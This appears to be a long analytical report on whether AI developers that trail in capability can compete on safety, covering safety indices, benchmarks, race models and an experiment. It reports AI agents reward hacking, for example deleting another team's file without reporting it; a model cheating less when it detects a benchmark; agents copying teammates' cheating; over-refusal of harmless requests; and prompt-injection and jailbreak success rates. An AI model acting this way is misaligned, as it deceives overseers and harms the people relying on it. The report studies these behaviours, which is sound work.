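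Other tests may make a model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Together, the two studies suggest that buyers can't correct every test score by the same amount, because the error can go either way and differs between models.

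### What evidence can a buyer get in 2026?

Most evidence about a model's safety comes from its developer. A *system card*, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the developer's tests and their results. The developer chooses and pays for the tests, so buyers can rarely compare two system cards directly. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer can't rule out that a model had seen the answers.

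A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, comes closer to what a hospital needs. A developer might argue that its model checks repeat prescriptions safely because it sends every unusual dose to a pharmacist, and give evidence for each step. But the developer usually writes and pays for this document too, and a buyer needs expertise to find any weak steps. Two developers could also both soundly argue that their systems are safe enough, even if one system failed four times as often as the other.

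Other evidence concerns how a company is run. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and a company that wants a certificate pays an auditor to check its procedures. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, points out that the standard doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risk is acceptable. A bank can therefore learn from the certificate that a supplier has assigned responsibility for AI risks, but not which of two certified suppliers has the safer model. At least one capability leader, Anthropic, is also certified, as it announced in January 2025.

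Published safety policies don't do much to distinguish developers either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers and found that all twelve included safeguards for releasing models and some form of accountability. The policies differ in detail, but a buyer would have to read them closely and then judge whether each developer will follow its own policy.

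The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies clearly different grades. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
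| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

The three capability leaders rank highest in this index, so no trailing developer can use it to show that it is safer than they are. The scores reflect a company's preparations for extreme risks, its whistleblowing policy and its openness as well as the behaviour of its models, so a hospital would learn little from them about whether a model gives wrong doses. The institute relies mostly on public documents and can't verify what companies say about themselves, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. A low score can therefore mean either poor safety or little published evidence.

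The experts were also sceptical of the evidence behind the better scores. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay some of their outside testers. One reviewer warned of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences in the largest risks were marginal.

Trailing developers do better on the transparency index. IBM scored 95, and the next two places went to Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses, and none is a capability leader. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues attribute this to companies wanting to avoid a bad score but having little reason to earn an excellent one. IBM's result shows that a trailing developer can stand out in an assessment by university researchers. But the index measures how much a company discloses,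 so a developer could score well by thoroughly documenting an unsafe model.

Standard tests of the models themselves should be more useful to a buyer. MLCommons runs one such test, AILuminate. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), it uses over 24,000 prompts that developers had not seen in advance. The prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems from 2024 and rates 12 of them "Good" or "Very Good".

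Such broad grades hide large differences. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which measures how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, a model graded "Good" gives unacceptable answers to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts, and one graded "Very Good" to between 0.1% and 7.7%. MLCommons tested 39 systems but removed their names from the results, so buyers can't use them to choose a supplier. MLCommons also warns that the benchmark's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

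MLCommons now plans a simple risk label for purchasing departments. Google and Microsoft, whose models the label could cover, are among its backers. Developers will be able to take practice tests before the official one. That may make models safer, but it will also help every developer reach the same grade, as in Lizzeri's example of a certificate that everyone holds.

Commercial testers publish more detailed comparisons. Gray Swan, a security company, names the models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps its questions private. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and leaves out data leaks, deception and bias for now.

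Government institutes also focus on dangerous uses, at public expense. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of whether models assist with dangerous chemistry. The data company Scale AI developed the test with advice from CAISI, the US government's AI centre. The institutes' results don't always help buyers choose. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) noted that Britain's institute once published results for five models without naming them.

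Much of this evidence therefore concerns external harm, but buyers pay for safety mainly to avoid private harm. A model that refuses to help a terrorist may still misread a prescription. Even a combined safety score can mislead, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that strict refusals, truthfulness and sensitivity to harm in context were largely separate. A hospital probably cares most about truthfulness and may find strict refusals a nuisance.

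The hospital's best evidence would come from its own records. It would have to check about 8,700 results to tell apart the two models in the break-even example. At five minutes each, the checks would take 725 hours and cost about $109,000 if a pharmacist's time costs $150 an hour. A hospital that loses $10,000 per failure gains $20 a task by choosing the safer model at equal prices, so the test would pay for itself after about 5,500 tasks. A large hospital might well do this, but a small clinic would have to rely on someone else's test, and both would need new evidence when the model changed.

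### What doubt costs the safer developer

If the buyer in the break-even example believes the safety difference is only a quarter as large as claimed, they expect the safer model to avoid 0.75 failures per 1,000 tasks instead of three. Choosing it is then justified only if each failure would cost them at least about $13,333, up from about $3,333.

In the market with losses up to $10,000, nobody would then choose the safer model at the same price. The trailing developer would have to cut its price from $16.67 a task to $1.67, while the leader charged $5.83. The trailing developer's market share would fall from 56% to 22%, and its earnings, averaged over all tasks in the market, would fall from $9.26 to $0.37 a task. If buyers believed less than a sixth of the difference, it would have no customers.

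Making the model safer would do little to solve this. If the trailing developer halved its failures to 0.5 per 1,000 and buyers still believed only a quarter of its advantage, its earnings would rise to $0.71. It would earn $2.96 if it left the model alone and persuaded buyers to believe half of its original advantage. A trailing developer in this position should therefore spend its next dollar on evidence that buyers can check, for example by paying for a trial on the hospital's own records.

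## Can a developer with weaker models have safer ones?

A trial on the hospital's own records helps a trailing developer only if its model does well. A capability leader starts with an advantage, because a model that understands prescriptions better will misread fewer of them. If every kind of safety improved with capability in this way, a trailing developer could never offer a safer product.

### Which kinds of safety improve with capability?

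*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety tests with tests of general ability. It collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. It then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. That score captured about 71% of the variation across the twelve tests.

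They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings agree completely, near zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one reverses the other. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety test that correlates about as strongly with capability measures much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low.

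| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |

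Several well-known safety tests therefore measured mostly capability. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Small changes to a test can change what it measures. Scores on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, have a correlation with capability of −37% when the questions lack the information needed to answer them and 77% when they include it. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting scores on the answerable questions as evidence of safety.

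The negative figures are more encouraging for trailing developers, because the more capable models flattered users more and behaved worse in the games. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures reflect how developers trained them, so a leader can train its next model to flatter less.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was also only weakly related to capability, with a 20% correlation with accuracy. This might matter to a hospital. Suppose the leader's model makes 50 errors in 1,000 prescriptions and gives no useful warning of them. A weaker model makes 100 errors but reports low confidence in 150 answers, including 90 of the wrong ones. If a pharmacist checks those 150 and catches the 90 errors, only 10 get through.

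For this, however, the model must also be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that claimed 90% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but its warnings would be useless. The Brier score, which rewards both abilities, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, so a weaker model will probably be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

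### How large is the safety tax?

A more recent and much larger study, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), ran 46 tests on 121 models with the providers' usual filters switched on. The tests cover nine areas, including factual accuracy, privacy, secure programming and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. One area measures whether a model answers harmless requests properly instead of refusing them.

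Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to do worse on harmless requests (correlation −0.39, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). Anthropic's Claude-3.5, for example, scored 99.3 out of 100 for handling harmful content safely but 67.2 on harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues treat this trade-off as a measure of the safety tax.

A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models, so developers have plenty of room to improve on both measures. Claude-4.5 scored higher than Claude-3.5 on jailbreaks (98.5, up from 70.5) and on harmless requests (82.3, up from 67.2). Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had similar scores to Claude-4.5, with 98.8 and 78.7, but did much worse on privacy and harmful content.

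The harmless requests in these tests are also written to look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Most customers rarely ask such questions. In the earlier break-even example, the safer model is the better choice at equal prices if a failure costs the buyer more than $3,333. If extra caution made it refuse one more task in a hundred, that figure would rise to $3,667. If it refused one more in ten, as it might in a hospital where staff constantly ask about overdoses, the figure would double to $6,667.

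The tax includes less helpful answers as well as refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open-weight models with copies that had their refusal mechanism removed. It gave both versions harmless but sensitive questions in six languages and had another AI model choose the more helpful response. The original often lost even when it did answer, mainly because its answer was less complete or gave fewer practical steps. The loss in helpfulness was usually larger in other languages than in English. In Chinese, safety training improved safety about as much as in English but reduced usefulness more. A trailing developer that trains its model carefully for Korean or Arabic speakers might therefore be able to make it safe for them with less loss of usefulness than a leader that works mainly in English.

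A safe model doesn't have to be very large. In Deniz and colleagues' tests, the overall score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only to 76.3 at 27 billion. Beyond about 4 billion parameters, the developer's choices in the later stages of training mattered more than size. Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B tied with Claude-4.5 at 80.0.

Gemma's result shows that a weaker model can be as safe as a stronger one, but Gemma's developer, Google, is a capability leader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the top seven models in the overall ranking. The best model from another developer, DeepSeek-R1, scored 76.9, compared with 81.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Part of this gap reflects ability, because the overall score includes factual accuracy and secure programming.

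Privacy is a more promising area for trailing developers. Privacy scores had little connection with most of the other scores, and they fell by more than two points between generations in five of the seven model families that Deniz and colleagues followed. GPT-5 scored 69.4, down from 91.1 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.7 and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84.2, both ahead of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude-4.5. These tests measure whether a model reveals personal information. They don't cover what the supplier does with patients' records, which a hospital would also need to know.

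### Do weaker models cheat more?

An AI agent can fail its customer by cheating, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. The agent makes a task look finished without doing what the customer wanted, or breaks a rule to finish it. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

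| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among them | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. On this test, the most capable models were also among the most honest, and none of the open-weight models from trailing developers scored close to them. A trailing developer that wants to sell trustworthy agents therefore starts well behind.

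Differences in training could explain much of why weaker models cheat more, so the results don't show that being weaker causes cheating. Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic cut its rate from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. The small gaps near the top also mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The test may also favour capable models. A weaker model may cheat because it can't solve the test's tasks honestly, yet behave well on the easier tasks a customer would give it. A capable model may also be better at detecting tests. In the small experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the task mentioned a benchmark.

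*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that more capable models did not try to cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones in tests of hacking skills. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI concludes that training methods have a large effect on cheating. Because it studied frontier models, its results are weaker evidence about developers that are far behind.

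Customers can reduce cheating through the instructions they give a model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under different instructions. A strict list of forbidden actions, with a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions. Trailing developers and leaders alike could build well-tested instructions into their products with little effort.

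A single agent's low rate of cheating may not hold when it works in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found, in experiments with six frontier models, that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. A customer that plans to use a team of agents needs a test of the whole team.

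Gray Swan also tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Google's models did best on this test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Success rates as high as the last two are a serious weakness for a developer selling to banks or hospitals, whose agents would read many messages from strangers.

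### How can a weaker model be safer?

A weaker model can do less damage if misused. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. TechInformed reported that K3 failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 of them on average, though the institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards.

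K3 attempted the attacks despite its own safeguards, and its lack of skill protected outsiders. This kind of safety disappears as the developer catches up, and it is hard to sell because it mainly prevents harm to outsiders. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents but can do more harm when used maliciously.

Restricting what a model may do protects the customer more directly. The agent that deleted another team's file could not have done so if it had been allowed only to suggest deletions. A leader's model can work under the same restrictions, so they don't make the trailing developer's model safer than the leader's. But they help the trailing developer compete, because extra capability is worth less when the job is narrow.

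A narrow job also lets a developer concentrate its safety work. Deniz and colleagues found that, on average, models scored 47 points higher against the kind of jailbreak they resisted best than against the kind they resisted worst. When they reweighted their results for six kinds of customer, such as healthcare providers and users of programming assistants, the top model changed in four cases, so a developer that doesn't top the overall ranking may still be the safest choice for one group.

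### What did Moonshot gain by leaving out hacking material?

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the company removed such material from both the text the model learned from and the practice tasks used in its later training.

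Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model, K3.1 Pro, solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. But the older K3 had solved 33.3%, which means the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made. This may be because finding software flaws relies on the same programming skill that Moonshot wanted its model to have.

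The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Any loss in programming ability from the cuts was small enough to leave the model competitive.

Removing material makes particular sense for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall it. However, users can teach the model some of what Moonshot left out through further training, or they can switch to DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks by Moonshot's count. Moonshot kept to its aim of not extending what freely available models can do, but the removal did little to limit what attackers can do.

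The cuts also give a hospital little reason to buy the model, since they are meant to prevent harm to third parties. A security company that tests its clients' defences may even prefer the uncut version.

### Can a trailing developer afford the work?

A leader can usually spend much more than a trailing developer on staff and computing power for safety work. Suppose a leader has revenue of $20 billion a year and spends 1% of it, or $200 million, on safety. A trailing developer with revenue of $500 million a year would have to spend 40% of it to match that, which would leave little for improving its model.

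More money doesn't guarantee safer models, though. Google has ample resources, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than any other model in Gray Swan's test. Meta is also rich, but it received half of Anthropic's score in the Future of Life Institute's index. A trailing developer with a narrow product also has fewer uses to make safe. A leader has to prepare its model for everything from homework to weapons research, while a supplier of prescription checks can spend its whole budget on that one task.

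Finding a model's faults can be quite cheap. In a public competition that Gray Swan (2025) ran with Britain's AI Security Institute, participants tried 1.8 million times to make 22 models misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes came to $171,800, or about $7,800 per model. That excludes the organisers' staff and computing costs, and a developer would still have to pay to fix the faults and retest the model.

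A trailing developer can also use others' published work. Deniz and colleagues let anyone run a model through their tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides programming tasks with planted loopholes, so developers can detect cheating automatically instead of relying on human or AI judges. Developers can also start from a leader's open-weight model and keep its safety training. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model scored 91.9 on jailbreaks in Deniz and colleagues' tests but only 72.4 on harmless requests, so a developer who builds on it inherits that weakness too.

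Further training can destroy the safety of the model a developer starts from. Trailing developers often improve a model by *distillation*, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. Deniz and colleagues found that one kind of distillation cut a model's score for handling misleadingly reworded questions from 56.9 to 2.6. They attribute the drop to training the model to copy the stronger model's exact answers without also correcting the answers it produces itself. A different method did much less damage to the same base model. A developer therefore has to repeat its safety tests after each round of training, even if the original model passed them.

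Distillation can also pass on gaps in what a leader's model will answer. The American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested that this could explain why K3 was good at general tasks but poor at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced attacks. If so, K3 was less dangerous partly because of Anthropic's safeguards.

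Published methods can help a trailing developer catch up on safety, but they rarely put it ahead because leaders can use them too. To get ahead, it needs something its rivals lack. For example, a company that has supplied pharmacies for years might have thousands of corrected prescriptions, which it could use to train its model to avoid the mistakes that matter most to its customers.

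## Does falling behind push a developer toward safety or away from it?

A trailing developer that could build a safer AI system may still choose not to, because making it safer would slow its attempt to catch up. Most formal work on the question treats AI development as a race, and in several of these race models the weaker competitor is less careful.

### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

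A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team. If the leader took every precaution, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 for losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.4, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile. The second team could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, for a payoff of less than 0.2, and it would get 0.2 by losing.

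The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here the leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it could have taken every precaution.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams are less careful. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.8, and one with a capability of 0.6 chooses 0.4. Cutting safety makes a team worse off only if it would have won anyway, and a weak team rarely would have, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

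The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than caution. If capabilities range up to 4, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

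A developer may also be too far behind to gamble on cutting corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, compares laggards to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are far behind give up, but those who are a little closer may cheat, because cutting a corner is their only chance of winning. In the paper's model, a laggard takes this gamble only if it is fairly capable and strongly dislikes the prospect of its rival winning.

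On this reasoning, a developer a few months behind is most tempted to skimp on safety, as the robotaxi company Cruise arguably did in its rush to catch Waymo. A developer with no hope of catching up has less to gain from rushing, and may do better by selling something other than capability.

### Why more firms mean more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows development. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

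A much simpler model with invented rules helps explain why. Each firm has the same budget, which it splits between speed and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, its chance of avoiding disaster is the fraction of its budget that it spent on safety. It gains only if it wins and avoids disaster. With n firms, each does best by spending (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed, which is 33% with two firms, 44% with five and 47% with ten.

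If one of two equal firms raises its spending on speed by 10%, its chance of winning grows by about 5%, because it already accounts for half of the spending. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance grows by about 9%. The firm sacrifices the same amount of safety in both cases, so it gains more from trading safety for speed when it has more competitors.

A poorer firm is in a similar position. If a firm has half its rival's budget, it spends 38% of its money on speed, while the richer firm spends 28%. The trailing firm is then less safe, even though both care equally about disaster.

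According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

In the simple model with two equal firms, suppose one commits to spending 28% on speed instead of 33%. Its rival now has a better chance of winning at any given speed, so it has more to lose from a disaster. The rival's best response is to cut its own spending on speed from 33% to 32%. The chance of disaster falls from 33% to 30%. The committed firm's chance of a safe win rises from 33.3% to 33.7%, but its rival's rises to 36.3%.

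Most of the benefit therefore goes to the rival. If the rival doesn't believe the promise, it keeps its speed at 33%, and the cautious firm does worse than if it had promised nothing. This gives a developer another reason to make its safety demonstrable, because a rival that can check the precautions is more likely to respond to them. But a small trailing developer has little influence over how fast the leaders need to go.

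Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer only when there are few firms. The pressure to race may also explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing heavily, since common rules would let each be careful without falling behind.

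Helping only the more careful firm can make the industry less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, computed how competitors respond when one of them gets cheaper computing power. A subsidy usually improved overall safety if the recipient was much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often reduced it if the recipient was only somewhat more safety-conscious. When safety measures greatly reduce performance, bringing a weaker firm closer to the leader also encourages both to be less careful. An investor who backs a trailing developer to make the industry safer therefore needs to know how much more careful that developer is than its competitors.

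### What did people do in an experimental race?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, choosing Safe moved a player forward one step and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average length of nine rounds.

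The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, but no round paid more than 2.4 points. The winner risked a setback that wiped out all of their earnings, while losing players did not. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

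These rules strongly rewarded occasional unsafe choices. In a nine-round game against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who also always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points. A player who chose Unsafe once would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that player's risk of a setback would be only 10%, and the average payoff would be about 99 points.

The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

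Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups. The lower risk may not be the only reason for the difference, because the researchers added this group in a later round of recruitment, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after their predictions failed. It also depends on which statistical model they use. In the table, a negative coefficient means that players chose Unsafe more often the further behind they were.

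| Statistical model | Effect of being one step further ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, ignoring the player's first-round choice | +0.106 | below 0.1 |
| Simple, including the first-round choice | +0.065 | above 0.1 |
| With interactions, ignoring the first-round choice | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| With interactions, including the first-round choice | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Mixed-effects model with interactions | −0.286 | 0.064 |

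The interaction terms let the effect of a player's position depend on what both players did in the previous round. The three negative estimates apply when both had just chosen Safe. Only one is statistically significant at the 5% level, and only barely. Taken at face value, that estimate means each step behind raises the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third.

The pattern reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice. If the opponent had chosen Safe, the interaction in the same model (+0.466, p = 0.011) changes the estimate from −0.296 to +0.170, so a player who had just taken a risk was more likely to take another when ahead. The experiment therefore offers only weak support for the idea that falling behind makes people reckless.

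The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In the model with the −0.296 result, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This finding was also exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that it doesn't isolate cause and effect. But it fits the theory that caution by one competitor encourages caution in another.

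The experiment had no customers, so a player who chose Safe could not charge more for it, and almost all the money went to the winner. The experiment therefore helps show how people behave in a race, but not whether a trailing company would choose to sell safety.

### When the weaker firm gains from lower standards

A newcomer can also benefit from being less safe than an established company, even in an ordinary market. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) argue that a large company's failures attract more attention from the public and regulators. A newcomer with few users can be less safe without drawing as much attention, and some rules apply only to models trained with large resources.

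The model uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, in place of a language model. Each company decides how much of its training data to label with answers that maximise performance and how much with answers that maximise safety, then trains on the mixture. The established company must meet a stricter safety limit, so it has to use more of the safety answers. Buyers prefer whichever company performs better, as long as it stays within its limit.

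Because the two sets of answers differ, the mixture keeps the established company's model below the best performance, and more data can't remove that error. The newcomer accepts a smaller compromise, so it can overtake the established company with finite data, even if its rival has infinite data.

When both companies have limited data, the amount the newcomer needs grows more and more slowly as the established company gains data. With settings based on real language models, if a small established company's data grows tenfold, the newcomer also needs ten times as much. If the established company is larger, the same increase means the newcomer needs about 5.6 times as much, and beyond a certain size the newcomer needs no more.

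The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if it faces similar safety demands. Against a rival with infinite data, halving the gap between the two developers' safety limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, or by about fifteen once the limits are closer together. If the newcomer chose a stricter limit than such a rival, it could never match the rival's performance.

Here the trailing firm wins by being lax, which is the reverse of competing on safety. The result holds only if buyers reward nothing but performance once a model meets its limit. A hospital that would pay more for fewer wrong doses is not such a buyer. But a trailing developer whose customers mostly want a cheap and capable assistant may well do better with low standards, at least until it grows large enough to attract scrutiny.

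### When business customers pay for safety

Tsoy's model of a supplier and its competing business customers is more hopeful, because safety raises the fees the supplier can charge. The difficulty is that the supplier pays for safety training before it negotiates those fees, and by then it can't undo the spending.

Suppose $1 million of training would save each of four customers $400,000 in accident costs. The total saving is $1.6 million, so the training should go ahead. But if the supplier splits the saving evenly with each customer, it collects only $800,000, so it doesn't invest.

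Customers can also train the model further on their own data. Tsoy finds that they generally invest more in this training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents can take sales from its competitors. This helps a supplier of safer models, since competition makes its customers value safety more. A legal minimum raises safety further, but a very strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

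The main model includes only one supplier, but a trailing developer's customers could turn to a capability leader instead. The developer can therefore charge them only for what its AI offers beyond the leader's.

### One prize or a lasting market?

The race models and the market models differ mainly in what a developer gets for coming second. If the first firm takes everything, a reputation for safety can't keep a trailing developer in business. In a lasting market with many kinds of buyers, a trailing developer can sell to the cautious ones, and the difference between its product and the leader's protects it from a price war.

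*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model of Armstrong and colleagues so that the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, so teams take fewer risks, as they do when enmity is lower. In the earlier example, the leader was 0.2 ahead and chose a safety level of 0.4. If it had to give away half of the prize, and every team valued the donations as highly as its own success, it would choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. A market in which several firms can make a profit should reduce the pressure to take risks in a similar way.

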